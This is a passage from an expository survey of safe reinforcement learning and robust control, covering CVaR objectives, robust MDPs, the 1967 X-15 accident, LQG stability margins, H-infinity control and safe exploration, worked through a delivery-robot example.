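where F⁻¹(u) is the return that separates the worst fraction u of runs from the others. The worst 5% of fast trips consists of the 1% that crash and another 4% that earn 10, so the CVaR is

(0.01 × (−100) + 0.04 × 10) / 0.05 = −12.

At α = 1%, the fast route has a CVaR of −100, far below the slow route's score of 8. At α = 100%, the fast route's CVaR equals its mean. The robot chooses the slow route for any α below 55%.

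Unlike variance, CVaR does not penalise a policy for unusually high returns. But CVaR at the 5% level gives two policies the same score if their worst 5% of returns are the same, even if their other returns differ greatly. Designers therefore often combine CVaR with the mean return or use it as a constraint.

### Why the best plan can change overnight

Buffet, Pietquin and Weng (2020) explain in *Reinforcement Learning* that an ordinary MDP has a single deterministic policy that is best from every state. Dynamic programming relies on this to compute the best action for a later step without knowing what happened earlier, and the agent will have no reason to choose differently when it reaches that step. Researchers call an objective with this property time-consistent, but most risk measures lack it.

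Suppose the robot maximises the mean plus the 5% CVaR of its total for the day. On 5% of days there are no parcels and the total is 0. On the other days a client pays 200 in advance, and then the robot picks its route. In the early morning, the worst 5% of days are the empty ones whichever route the robot plans to take, because even a crash would leave the total at 100 on a day with parcels. The CVaR is therefore 0 for both routes, and the robot plans to take the fast one because its mean is higher. Once the 200 has arrived, the robot applies the same objective to the rest of the day's total. Adding the mean and the CVaR now gives 8.9 − 12 = −3.1 for the fast route and 8 + 8 = 16 for the slow one, so the robot takes the slow route instead.

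Even exponential utility loses the property when rewards are discounted. Discounting shrinks the stakes of later trips, and an agent with exponential utility is more willing to take a given gamble when the stakes are small. A robot that makes one trip a day, with β = −0.02 and γ = 0.9, would plan to take the slow route for seven days and the fast route from the eighth day onwards. If it planned afresh on the eighth day, it would choose the slow route again. Stratton Jaquette's *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes* (1976) showed that optimal policies under exponential utility need not be stationary, meaning that the best action in a state can depend on the date. According to the lecture notes *Risk Sensitive MDPs*, the solution depends on how one interprets the discounting. One way to avoid this problem is to leave rewards undiscounted, as in *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement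 Learning* (Su, Hau and colleagues, 2025).

Variance is also hard to optimise. How much a return adds to the variance depends on the overall mean, which depends on what the agent does in every other state, so the problem cannot be split into a separate problem for each state. Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved that optimising mean minus variance is NP-hard in general. No known algorithm solves every such problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

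One of the two main repairs is to add the running total of rewards to the state, just as a constrained agent's state can include its remaining cost allowance. Nicole Bäuerle and Ulrich Rieder's *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (2014) shows that an ordinary MDP with an extended state like this can handle a wide range of certainty equivalents. The extension makes the set of states much larger.

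The other repair applies the risk measure at every step, to the value of the next state, instead of once to the total. Plans then stay consistent, but the objective becomes hard to interpret and often very severe. Taking the worst 5% at each of two successive steps can mean planning for events with a probability of 0.25%. Learning can also be slow. Ruszczynski and Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning With Markov Risk Measures And Multipattern Risk Approximation*, prove a bound on regret, the total shortfall from optimal performance over K episodes, that grows as H²Nᴴ√K, where H is the number of steps in an episode and N is a batch size. With N = 2, the factor Nᴴ is about 1,000 for ten steps and about a million for twenty. This is an upper bound, so learning may be faster in practice.

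### How CVaR became learnable

García and Fernández found little to report on learning with CVaR. One algorithm from 2010 estimated the whole distribution of returns, but it had proved effective only on a problem with 14 states. The tool that made larger problems approachable came from finance. In 2000 Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev showed that CVaR is itself the answer to a simple optimisation problem. For returns, it reads

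CVaR_α(G) = max over ν of { ν − (1/α) E[max(0, ν − G)] }.

The value of ν that maximises the expression in braces is the value-at-risk, so the tail doesn't have to be identified first. For the fast route at α = 5% and ν between −100 and 10, the expression is ν − 20 × 0.01 × (ν + 100) = 0.8ν − 20. It rises to −12 at ν = 10, then falls because ordinary trips start to count as shortfalls. For a fixed ν, the formula contains only an ordinary expectation, which an agent can estimate by averaging over runs. The agent can then improve ν and the policy together.

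Policy-gradient methods were a natural fit for objectives that penalise risk because they need no Bellman equation. Such a method gives the policy adjustable parameters, estimates from sampled runs how a small change in them would alter the objective, and moves them in the direction that improves it. It searches for the best plan as judged from the start of the run and does not address the problem of consistency.

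Yinlam Chow and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh (2014), in *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs*, combined the formula with a Lagrange multiplier to minimise expected cost under a limit on CVaR. Their algorithms use separate speeds of update, as Borkar's does, with ν the fastest, and they tested them on a problem of when to stop and accept a price. Aviv Tamar, Yonatan Glassner and Mannor (2015), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived a direct estimate of the gradient and used it to train a risk-sensitive player of the game Tetris. Both papers prove convergence only to a local optimum. The procedure of Tamar, Glassner and Mannor has three steps:

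1. Run the current policy N times and sort the runs by return.
2. Keep the worst αN runs, and let ν be the highest return among them.
3. Average (G − ν) Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) over those runs, and move the policy's parameters in that direction.

The sum in the last step points in the direction that makes the run's actions more likely. G − ν is negative or zero, so the update makes the actions in bad runs less likely, especially those in the worst runs.

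Suppose the robot takes the fast route half the time and makes 1,000 trips. About five end in a crash. The worst 50 trips are these five and 45 slow ones, so ν is 8 and the slow trips contribute nothing to the gradient. The gradient comes entirely from the five crashes, and it correctly indicates that raising the probability of the fast route by 0.1 would lower the CVaR by about 2.2. A batch of only 100 trips has a 61% chance of containing no crash, in which case the estimated gradient is zero. Because the method learns caution from crashes, it needs either a great many runs or a simulator in which crashes do no damage.

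### Average limits and the tail in recent experiments

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measured how policies trained under a limit on expected cost behave in bad episodes. They used Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, with a cost limit of 25 per episode. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and averaged the cost of the ten episodes with the highest cost.

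Across five standard algorithms and three navigation tasks, the worst tenth of episodes had costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most of these policies also exceeded the limit on average, though, so they provide little evidence about whether a policy can meet an average limit and still have dangerous episodes. The table shows the three relevant results, with a more typical policy for comparison. SAC-Lagrangian is a neural-network learner that puts a multiplier on average cost, and OQ-SAC is Tetteh and Fleming's own algorithm, which penalises the CVaR of cost.

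| Algorithm and task | Return | Mean cost | Mean cost of worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian, PointGoal1 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization, PointGoal1 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, PointPush1 | 0.0 | 8 | 76 |
| OQ-SAC, PointPush1 | −0.1 | 20 | 204 |

Policies can meet an average limit and still exceed it in the tail, here by factors of three to eight. But the three policies that did so earned little or no reward, and no navigation policy in this experiment did its task well, met the average limit and still failed in the tail.

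McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) give a cleaner example, designed for the purpose, in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. An agent can cross a maze by a long path, which always has a cost of 4, or a short path, which has a cost of 2, or 20 when a guard is present (probability 0.15). The cost limit is 5. The short path meets this limit on average, with a mean cost of 4.7, but its worst 5% of episodes each have a cost of 20. SAC-Lagrangian did not settle on the long path in any of ten training runs.

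An algorithm that limits CVaR ought to choose the long path, but one called WCSAC did so in only 60% of runs, and in 30% when the guard appeared with probability 0.1. McCarthy and colleagues observed agents that got stuck and took neither path. They think the agents overestimated the cost of the long path early in training and then avoided it, so never learned that it was safe. Their own method, ORAC, trains several estimators and steers the agent towards actions that look good when the estimators' disagreement is interpreted optimistically. It found the long path in 100% and 80% of runs respectively. The maze was somewhat favourable, since McCarthy and colleagues had placed a small bonus in one corner to draw agents towards the long path. They also do not claim safety during training.

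On two harder navigation tasks, penalising the tail reduced both the cost of the worst episodes and the reward. With a cost limit of 10, SAC-Lagrangian's worst quarter of episodes had a cost of 31 on PointGoal1 and 36 on PointButton1. ORAC reduced these to 10 and about 13, but its reward was 7% and 23% lower. In a simulation of a building that had to stay comfortable through power cuts, ORAC met its tail limit, but its score for saving energy was more than twice as bad as SAC-Lagrangian's.

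Tetteh and Fleming had no such success on the same two navigation tasks. They tried four kinds of stricter or tail-aware constraint in 38 training runs, and as the penalties increased, the reward collapsed while the tail stayed far above the limit. McCarthy and colleagues used episodes of 400 steps instead of 1,000, though both limits allow the same cost per step. They also trained for 5 million steps, against 1 million in Tetteh and Fleming's main comparisons, and measured the worst quarter instead of the worst tenth. Tetteh and Fleming's failure may therefore reflect too little training or a stricter test, and it doesn't prove that the tail in these tasks can't be controlled.

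On four locomotion tasks that assigned a cost for exceeding a speed limit, OQ-SAC kept the worst tenth of episodes within the cost limit in every training run on three tasks and in four of five runs on the other. It did not need the CVaR penalty on the two tasks where Tetteh and Fleming removed it, and in single runs a lower limit on average cost also worked. They suggest that tail costs can be controlled when a policy can often produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. A runner that stays below the speed limit still earns most of its reward, whereas on PointButton1 only 7% of OQ-SAC's episodes were safe. The evidence for this explanation is thin, because every success was on a locomotion task and every failure on a navigation task, and the two groups differ in many other ways.

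## Planning and control when the model is wrong

Penalising risk does not protect an agent whose model has the probabilities wrong. Control engineers faced the problem of inaccurate models decades before reinforcement learning researchers did, because a controller designed for a slightly wrong model can shake a machine apart.

### Feedback and stability margins

A feedback controller measures what the plant is doing and bases its next action on the measurement. Suppose the delivery robot is x centimetres to the right of the centre of its lane. At regular intervals it steers left by kx, where the number k is called the gain. The designer's model assumes that one unit of steering moves the robot one centimetre, but the real figure is b centimetres. The error then develops as

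xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − bkxₜ = (1 − bk)xₜ,

and it dies out if bk lies between 0 and 2. With k = 1 and an accurate model, the error disappears in one step. If new tyres raise b to 1.5, the robot overshoots, but each error is half the size of the last. At b = 2.1 each error is 10% larger than the last, and the robot swerves off the road.

The gain margin is the factor by which the plant's response can exceed the modelled response before the loop becomes unstable. It is 2 when k = 1 and only 1.05 when k = 1.9. Delay can also make a loop less stable. If the robot steers by its position one step earlier, with k = 1 and b = 1, an error of 10 centimetres swings from side to side forever. The phase margin is the extra lag a loop can tolerate, expressed as an angle, with 360 degrees for a full cycle of the oscillation.

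Designers often want a high gain anyway, because it can correct errors quickly and suppress outside disturbances. The higher gain reduces the margin.

### The X-15 crash of 1967

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968, at up to 6.7 times the speed of sound. A control surface that works well in dense air has little effect near the edge of space, so the number b changed enormously during a single flight. One of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, had a controller called the MH-96 that adjusted its own gain. According to *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, the MH-96 filtered its own output for oscillation at around 0.5 cycles per second, where signs of instability would appear. It lowered the gain if the oscillation exceeded a threshold and raised it otherwise. This kept the gain about as high as stability allowed,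 with a small margin by design. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 at least as highly as the two aircraft with conventional controllers, especially during re-entry.

On 15 November 1967 the X-15-3 broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reconstructs the flight from NASA's records. One minute after launch, the motor of a scientific experiment began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. Nobody had tested the experiment for flight conditions, because management did not require such tests for equipment that was not critical to flight. The aircraft slowly drifted to the right while ground control told Adams that he was on course. Near the top of the climb he went into a spin, and half a minute later he came out of it in an inverted dive. Seven seconds after that, the MH-96 went into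 a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation that drove the control surfaces back and forth to the end of their travel. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds later.

Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate when its gain was at or near the maximum. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes trouble during development, before the first flight, with the speed limits of the actuators that move the control surfaces. Barshi and colleagues attribute the loads that destroyed the aircraft to the oscillation, but they attribute the spin to the electrical fault, a confusing display and a ground crew that did not abort the mission despite clear signs of malfunction. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, similarly stress how failures in the power supply, controls and instruments combined to affect the pilot's decisions.

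Dydek and colleagues attributed more of the accident to the controller. In a simulation published in 2008, they represented the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effect on one control surface. With the simulated MH-96, the aircraft drifted, dived and spun, and the controller's gains began to oscillate. A modern adaptive controller, which allowed for weakened controls and the limits of the actuators, completed the same flight. Their evidence is too narrow to support their conclusion that every flight in the programme would have been safe with such a controller. They tested a single failure, chosen to stand in for the real one, had no flight recordings to compare it with, and could not reproduce Adams's recovery from the spin. The accident is also a single case. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) reports that no other aerospace vehicle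 with an adaptive flight control system had lost its crew in a flight accident.

### Optimal controllers with no margin

While the X-15 was flying, control theorists were turning design into an optimisation problem. In the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the plant follows linear equations, and the controller minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and squared control effort. If the controller can measure the whole state, the solution has generous margins whatever the plant. The loop stays stable if the plant responds half as strongly as modelled or arbitrarily more strongly, and it has a phase margin of at least 60 degrees. (These guarantees assume that the controller acts continuously. The lane-keeping robot, which steers at intervals, has smaller margins.)

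Real controllers rarely measure the whole state. The linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) design assumes partial measurements with Gaussian noise. It adds a Kalman filter, which computes the best estimate of the state from the model and the measurements so far, and then applies the LQR solution as if the estimate were the true state. In *Control System Design*, Bernhardsson and Åström write that LQG became popular because it automated the design of controllers with many inputs and outputs, took reasonable computing effort and gave an absolute standard of performance. Engineers used it in spacecraft and aircraft, for which good models were often available.

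Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, asked whether the guarantees survived the addition of the filter. The abstract reads, in full, "There are none." He proved it with a single example that has two state variables, one input and one measurement. Let q be the weight on errors relative to control effort, and let σ be the strength of the noise that disturbs the plant. The optimal controller and filter have gains proportional to

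f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

Suppose the real plant responds to its input m times as strongly as the model predicts. Doyle showed that the loop can be stable only if m is less than 1 + 1/(df). With q = σ = 1, a response 6% stronger than modelled makes the system unstable. With q = σ = 10,000, an excess of one part in 10,000 or a shortfall of 1% makes it unstable. By choosing q and σ large enough, Doyle could make the margin as small as he liked.

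Each of these controllers is optimal for its model. The optimisation uses only that model, so it does not penalise a solution that depends on the model being exact. Doyle noted that engineers had often treated large values of q and σ as informal ways to make a design less sensitive to error, but in his example they made it more sensitive. He advised checking the margins of each design individually. He also suggested adding fictitious noise when designing the filter, which trades some optimality for robustness.

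### Control as a game against a disturbance

The robust-control programme that followed included model error in the control problem. One of its foundations was the small-gain theorem, which George Zames had proved in the 1960s. A system's gain is the largest factor by which it can amplify a signal, where the signal's size is the square root of its energy. By the theorem, two stable systems that feed into each other form a stable loop if the product of their gains is below 1.

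To use the theorem, an engineer treats the model error as a separate system inside the loop. For the lane-keeping robot, this system takes the steering command and returns the movement that the model left out. With k = 1, the rest of the loop has a gain of 1, so an error system with a gain below 1 cannot make the loop unstable. That covers every b strictly between 0 and 2, and b can even vary over time if it stays a fixed distance away from both 0 and 2. With k = 1.9, the rest of the loop has a gain of 19, and the theorem guarantees stability only if b is within about 5% of its modelled value. The upper limit is exact, but the robot would be stable at any constant b between 0 and 1.05, so the theorem fails to cover many harmless errors. Doyle later developed a sharper test that accounts for where in the plant the errors can occur.

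In 1981 Zames proposed choosing the controller that minimises the worst amplification. The gain defined above is known as the H-infinity norm, after the mathematical space to which such systems belong, and the method is H-infinity control. It can be stated as a game between a controller, which picks u, and a disturbance w:

min over u, max over w: ∫ ( |z(t)|² − γ²|w(t)|² ) dt,

where z collects the errors and control efforts that the designer wants to keep small. The number γ sets the price of a disturbance. If the controller can hold the integral at or below zero for every w, starting from rest, then no disturbance is ever amplified by more than γ, and the designer looks for the smallest γ at which this is possible. When γ is very large, disturbances are too expensive to use, and the controller approaches the ordinary optimal one. In 1989 Doyle and three colleagues showed how to solve the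 game by solving two matrix equations much like those of LQG, which made the method practical.

Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya brought the game into reinforcement learning. In "Robust Reinforcement Learning", published in full in 2005, they trained a controller to maximise reward while a second learner chose disturbances to minimise it, with a penalty for large disturbances. Both learners used the same estimated value function. Morimoto and Doya tested the method on a simulated pendulum. Near the upright position, where the equations are almost linear, the learned policy matched the solution from H-infinity theory. On the harder task of swinging the pendulum up from below, the policy still worked after they changed the pendulum's weight and friction, whereas a policy from standard reinforcement learning failed. They also obtained a robust policy for a pole mounted on a moving cart. These problems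 were small and simulated, but they show that training against an opponent can prepare a policy for changes that were absent from training, presumably because extra weight or friction acts on the pendulum much as a push does.

### Robust Markov decision processes

In a problem with discrete states, such as "at the depot" and "crashed", it is natural to treat the transition probabilities as uncertain. A robust MDP replaces each known distribution p(· | s, a) with a set P(s, a) of distributions that might be the true one. The value of a policy is its expected return under the worst members of these sets, and the planner looks for the policy with the highest value. Authors often describe the choice of the worst distributions as the move of an adversary called nature.

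Suppose the robot's designers know only that the crash probability on the fast route lies between 0.005 and 0.03. The route is worth 9.45 at 0.005 and 6.7 at 0.03. The robot judges the route by its worst value, and 6.7 is less than the slow route's 8, so it takes the slow route. Only the upper end of the range affects this decision. The robot would take the fast route if the upper end were below the break-even probability of about 0.018.

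Operations researchers had studied such problems since the early 1970s. Andrew Bagnell, Andrew Ng and Jeff Schneider revived them for reinforcement learning in 2001, and two groups then worked out the theory independently. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, proved that under one condition the worst value of the best policy satisfies a robust Bellman equation:

v(s) = maxₐ min over p in P(s, a) of Σₛ′ p(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ].

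γ is again the discount factor. The planner can solve this equation by repeated substitution, as in ordinary dynamic programming, with an extra minimisation for each state and action. An optimal policy can be deterministic and depend only on the current state.

Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, reached the same equation and solved the minimisation efficiently for sets based on statistical estimates. They claimed that robustness came "at practically no extra computing cost". But when Iyengar timed robust planning with a related kind of set, it took almost twice as long as ordinary planning on problems with 500 states and nearly five times as long with 2,000, though he warned that his code was not optimised. Iyengar credited Nilim and El Ghaoui with the computational results but complained that they had not recognised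 the condition on which the equation depends.

### Rectangularity

That condition, called rectangularity, requires that the probabilities for one state and action never restrict the possible probabilities for another. The name comes from the shape of the combined set. If one unknown probability can be anywhere in one interval and another anywhere in a second, the possible pairs fill a rectangle.

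Many real uncertainties aren't rectangular. Suppose the robot makes two deliveries a day, in different districts, each with a slow and a fast route. One district is icy, but nobody knows which. The crash probability on the fast route is 0.03 in the icy district and 0.005 in the other. If the robot crashes, a spare makes the second delivery. Driving fast in both districts is worth 9.45 + 6.7 = 16.15 whichever is icy, and driving slowly in both is worth 16, so the robot should drive fast. A rectangular model allows both districts to be icy at once. In that worst case, driving fast is worth only 13.4, so the robot drives slowly.

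Dropping rectangularity gives the right answer here, but the Bellman equation no longer holds. Driving fast in only one district has a worst value of 14.7, the lowest of the sensible plans, so the best action in one district depends on what the robot does in the other, and a planner cannot treat the states separately. With two districts it can compare all the plans, but for general uncertainty sets the problem is NP-hard. Even finding the worst value of a single fixed policy is NP-hard, because one unknown quantity can affect many states and the return is not a linear function of it.

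A compromise called s-rectangularity lets nature choose separately for each state but links its choices for the different actions in that state. Suppose the robot is at a depot with two fast roads, exactly one of which is icy. Either road alone has a worst-case value of 6.7. If the robot picks a road by tossing a coin, and the ice does not depend on the toss, its expected return is (9.45 + 6.7)/2 = 8.075, which is higher than the slow route's. This version still has a Bellman equation, but the best policy may need to randomise.

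Rectangularity also lets nature choose afresh at every visit. That suits a crash risk that changes with the traffic, but not a fixed risk that the robot doesn't know. Iyengar proved that this distinction makes no difference to the value of a stationary policy, one that always does the same thing in the same state. But it does affect what the robot should do over many trips. If the risk is fixed, the robot could learn something useful for later trips by taking the fast route a few times, so the best policy changes as evidence accumulates. In the rectangular model, the robot can learn nothing from past trips about nature's next choice, so it has no reason to experiment and always takes the slow route.

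### Risk aversion as a form of robustness

Exponential utility, introduced earlier as an attitude to chance, turns out to be a way of guarding against a wrong model. Let p̂ be the estimated distribution, and let D(p‖p̂) be the relative entropy of another distribution p,

D(p‖p̂) = Σ p log(p/p̂),

which is zero when the two agree and grows as they diverge. For any positive θ,

−θ log E[exp(−G/θ)] = min over p of { Eₚ[G] + θ D(p‖p̂) },

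where the expectation on the left uses p̂. The left side is the certain equivalent with β = −1/θ. On the right, nature may choose any distribution but pays θ for each unit of divergence from the estimate.

The robot with β = −0.02 valued the fast route at about 6.1. Here θ = 50, and the minimising distribution raises the crash probability from 1% to 8.4%. The expected return at that probability is 0.8, and adding the penalty of 5.3 for changing the distribution gives 6.1 again. The risk-averse robot therefore behaves exactly like a risk-neutral robot that plans with an exaggerated crash probability.

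The same identity holds for runs of many steps if rewards are undiscounted and nature can change the probabilities at each step. David Jacobson discovered a version for linear systems in 1973, and Keith Glover and Doyle connected it to H-infinity control in 1988. Iyengar used the one-step formula to solve robust MDPs with a hard limit on D(p‖p̂), where θ is the Lagrange multiplier for the limit. CVaR at level α also has a robust interpretation, as the worst expected return when nature may multiply the probability of any run by up to 1/α. At 5%, nature can raise the robot's crash probability from 1% to 20%, which makes the expected return 0.2 × (−100) + 0.8 × 10 = −12, the CVaR calculated earlier.

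The formulas agree, but designers set their parameters for different reasons. A set of plausible models should shrink as data accumulate, while a person's dislike of risk does not have to. If a million trips confirm a crash rate of 1%, a robust planner will take the fast route, but a robot with β fixed at −0.02 will still avoid it.

### How much caution is too much

The usual complaint about robust planning is that it prepares for a world worse than any likely to exist. Rectangularity contributes to this by allowing all the separate worst cases to occur together. The size of the uncertainty sets matters as much, and researchers in the 2000s improved on older work that took these sets as given.

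Iyengar derived these sets from data. If the robot has taken the fast route n times, then at 95% confidence the set contains every p with D(p‖p̂) ≤ 1.92/n. One crash in 100 trips gives an upper limit of about 3.5% and a worst-case value of 6.1, so the robot goes slow. Ten crashes in 1,000 trips give 1.7% and a worst-case value of 8.2, so it goes fast. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* uses the same general approach. It constructs a confidence region from an observed history and chooses the policy with the best worst case within that region. At the chosen level of confidence, the robot will then do at least as well as its calculated worst case.

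These sets are least reliable for events that have never happened. If the robot completes 50 fast trips without a crash, the probability of a crash under p̂ is zero. D(p‖p̂) is then infinite for any p that allows a crash, so the set contains only the model in which crashes are impossible, and even the robust robot drives fast. Iyengar's looser set, which limits the sum of the absolute differences between p and p̂, avoids this false certainty, but it would allow crash probabilities above 10%, so the robot would plan for a risk more than ten times the true one.

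Iyengar also measured what caution costs, on randomly generated problems in which the planner must decide when to stop and collect a reward. At 95% confidence, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the ordinary policy when the estimated model was correct. In the worst case, it earned more than 2.5 times as much. He suggested that the two policies differed in only a few critical states. Iyengar called these experiments preliminary, and they give limited support to the method, since the robust policy won on the very measure that it was designed to maximise. (The formula printed for the ordinary policy's worst case is also identical to the one for the robust policy, presumably by mistake.)

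Another reply is to define the worst case differently. Standard *maximin* planning maximises the lowest return. *Regret Based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2015) instead minimises the largest regret, the shortfall from what the best policy for the true probabilities would have earned. With a crash probability between 0.005 and 0.03, the fast route's largest regret is 8 − 6.7 = 1.3. The slow route's is 9.45 − 8 = 1.45, because the robot may be missing out on a safe fast road. A robot that had to choose one route would therefore drive fast. Randomising with a 53% chance of the fast route lowers the largest regret to about 0.7.

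Distributionally robust planning uses partial knowledge of how likely the different models are. Suppose the designers are at least 80% sure that the crash probability is 0.005, and otherwise believe it is 0.03. Under the worst belief consistent with this, the expected return is 0.8 × 9.45 + 0.2 × 6.7 = 8.9, and the robot takes the fast route. The difficulty is then to justify the 80% figure. Recent authors also use the name for ordinary robust MDPs whose sets of possible models surround a simulator's estimate.

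Much of the newer theory concerns how much data is needed to learn a robust policy. In 2023 Laixi Shi and colleagues showed that the amount depends on the distance measure used to define the uncertainty set. With total variation, which is half the sum of absolute differences in probability, learning a robust policy never needs more samples than learning an ordinary one, up to minor factors, but with chi-square divergence, another common measure, it can need far more. Others have returned to the problem of coupled uncertainties. In 2025 Navdeep Kumar and colleagues identified a class of non-rectangular sets that avoids the general hardness result. These sets limit the total error across all states, so they can represent a model that is somewhat wrong in a few places without assuming that it is as wrong as possible everywhere.

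## Exploring without irreversible mistakes

A cautious planner avoids the fast route until it has evidence that the route is safe, and the delivery robot can only collect that evidence by driving the route. The fast route is the better choice if its crash probability is below about 1.8%. To be 95% confident of this, the robot needs about 164 fast trips in a row without a crash, because a route with a 1.8% crash rate would produce such a run only 5% of the time. At the true crash rate of 1%, the robot has about an 81% chance of crashing before it completes those trips.

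Scheduling the trips differently would not help, since each uneventful trip provides the same small amount of evidence. Safe exploration therefore needs outside knowledge, as García and Fernández argued, and its guarantees hold only if that knowledge is correct.

### Teachers

Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng used a human pilot to teach a computer to fly a model helicopter. The pilot flew a manoeuvre, and the computer fitted a model of the helicopter's dynamics to the recordings. It then calculated a policy that did well in the model and used it to fly the helicopter. If the flight went worse than predicted, the computer refitted the model with the new data included and tried again.

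In 2005 Abbeel and Ng proved that this loop produces a policy nearly as good as the teacher's without deliberate exploration. A policy that does well in the model either flies the helicopter about as well as predicted or takes it somewhere the model is wrong, in which case the flight improves the model. The proof limits the number of flights that go worse than predicted, but one of them could be a crash. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues pointed out in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008) that the approach also relies on a teacher who acts safely and, preferably, close to optimally.

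A teacher can instead give advice during learning. In a 1997 method by Jeffery Clouse, the learner asks for help when its highest and lowest action values in a state are nearly equal, taking this as a sign of uncertainty. In a maze, most actions really do have similar values, so near-equal values are a poor sign of uncertainty. The learner can also fail to ask when it needs help. After 50 lucky trips, the delivery robot values the fast route at 10 and the slow one at 8. These values are far enough apart that it doesn't ask, although it has never learned about crashes.

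In García and Fernández's own 2012 algorithm, the learner followed the teacher whenever its state was too far from any state it remembered. With a fixed threshold, the learner can turn to the teacher too late, so in 2013 they made the chance of following the teacher rise gradually with distance. This works if the danger is in unfamiliar states, but the delivery robot crashes on a road it has driven many times, so distance would give no warning.

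Other methods rely on the teacher to watch and step in, which requires constant attention and quick reactions. Researchers later tested this idea with deep reinforcement learning. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) lists recent work that needs less supervision. In this work, the learner may ask a mentor only a limited number of questions, yet its regret is still provably bounded in environments where some mistakes are permanent. The mentor must still give good answers.

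### Backup controllers

A second controller can replace the teacher and avoid the problem of fatigue. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, a complicated controller of uncertain quality runs the plant, with a simple, well-understood controller as backup. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the plant leaves the set of states from which that controller can recover. The complicated controller can then make serious errors without causing an accident, provided that this set has been identified correctly.

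Hans and colleagues, all at Siemens, wanted to use this kind of protection when training a system to run gas turbines. They called a transition fatal if its reward fell below a threshold. A state is supercritical if no policy can guarantee avoiding a fatal transition from there. In a critical state, some policy can still guarantee this, but at least one action is fatal or leads to a supercritical state.

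Supercritical states can look harmless. In Hans and colleagues' simulated turbine, more fuel gives more power but makes the combustion chamber hum. At each step the humming is multiplied by twice the fuel level, so it grows whenever fuel is above 0.5. The controller can cut fuel by only 0.05 per step. With fuel at 0.9 and humming at 0.8, the turbine seems safe, because humming at that fuel level becomes fatal only above 10. But even if the controller cuts fuel at every step, humming reaches 7.8 by the time fuel is down to 0.55, exceeding the fatal level of about 7.5 at that fuel level.

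Their learner therefore estimates the lowest reward it would receive if it took an action and then switched to the backup policy. It takes the action only if this estimate is above the threshold. It explores outwards from its starting state one level at a time, and the backup policy leads it back from unknown states.

In two experiments the learner never made a fatal transition. In one it used a simple hand-written backup, and in the other it learned its backup from 324 recorded steps by a teacher. The learned backup was worse at avoiding low rewards, so more actions looked unsafe and the learner explored a smaller area. The data from either experiment were enough for a standard algorithm to match the optimal policy's average reward of 1.166.

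The method's weak point is its estimate of the lowest reward, which the learner gets by fitting a curve to past data and extending it to untried actions. If the estimate is too high, the agent can enter a supercritical state, from which no backup is guaranteed to save it. Hans and colleagues left analyzing these errors to future work. Their turbine was also deterministic and had only two state variables.

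*Learning When Not to Learn* identifies two further assumptions in much recent work with a safe fallback action, namely that the harm from one step is bounded and that the fallback satisfies the constraint by a known margin. Suppose the delivery robot has a limit of 0.005 expected crashes per trip and a slow route on which it never crashes. It can try an unknown road on 0.5% of its trips and stay within the limit even if it crashes there every time. If a single mistake could be arbitrarily bad, no nonzero probability of experimenting would be low enough. *Learning When Not to Learn* studies that case, with an agent that can abstain.

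### Lyapunov functions

*Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Perkins and Barto, 2002) ensures safety through the choice of actions available to the agent. A Lyapunov function L assigns each state a number that falls as the system moves, like the energy of a ball that friction brings to rest. Suppose that L is positive everywhere outside a target set and that every available action either reaches the target or lowers L by at least Δ. The system then reaches the target within L/Δ steps, rounded up, whatever actions the agent chooses, even random ones.

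Perkins and Barto tested this on a simulated pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly, so the agent had to swing it back and forth. The pendulum's energy is 0 when it hangs at rest and 2 when it balances upright, so they set L to 2 minus the energy. Pushing in the direction of motion adds energy. One learner could only switch between two controllers that pushed this way, one with full torque and one with half, both adjusted to avoid getting stuck. Another could apply full torque in either direction or use a controller designed for balancing near the top.

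| | Energy-raising controllers only | No guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 learning trials that reached the goal | 100% | 88.4% |
| Mean time, first 10 learning trials | 25.4 s | 317 s |
| Longest learning trial | 34.6 s | Stopped at the 900 s limit |
| Mean time, last 1,000 test trials | 21.0 s | 18.7 s |

The restricted learner performed far better at the start but was about 12% slower at the end. The fastest policies sometimes push against the pendulum's motion to turn it round sooner. This briefly lowers its energy, which the guarantee rules out.

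A third learner had both the energy-raising controllers and the two raw torques. During training it took a random action 10% of the time, which ensured that it would eventually reach the top. In test trials it took no random actions, so it could repeat a bad choice forever. It failed in 4% of its first ten tests.

The guarantee depends on L falling in the real plant as it does in the equations. If friction in the joint removed energy faster than the motor supplied it, the pendulum might never reach the upright position. Perkins and Barto also warned that finding a suitable function can be difficult. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) later used such functions to enforce the cost limits of constrained MDPs during training and deployment.

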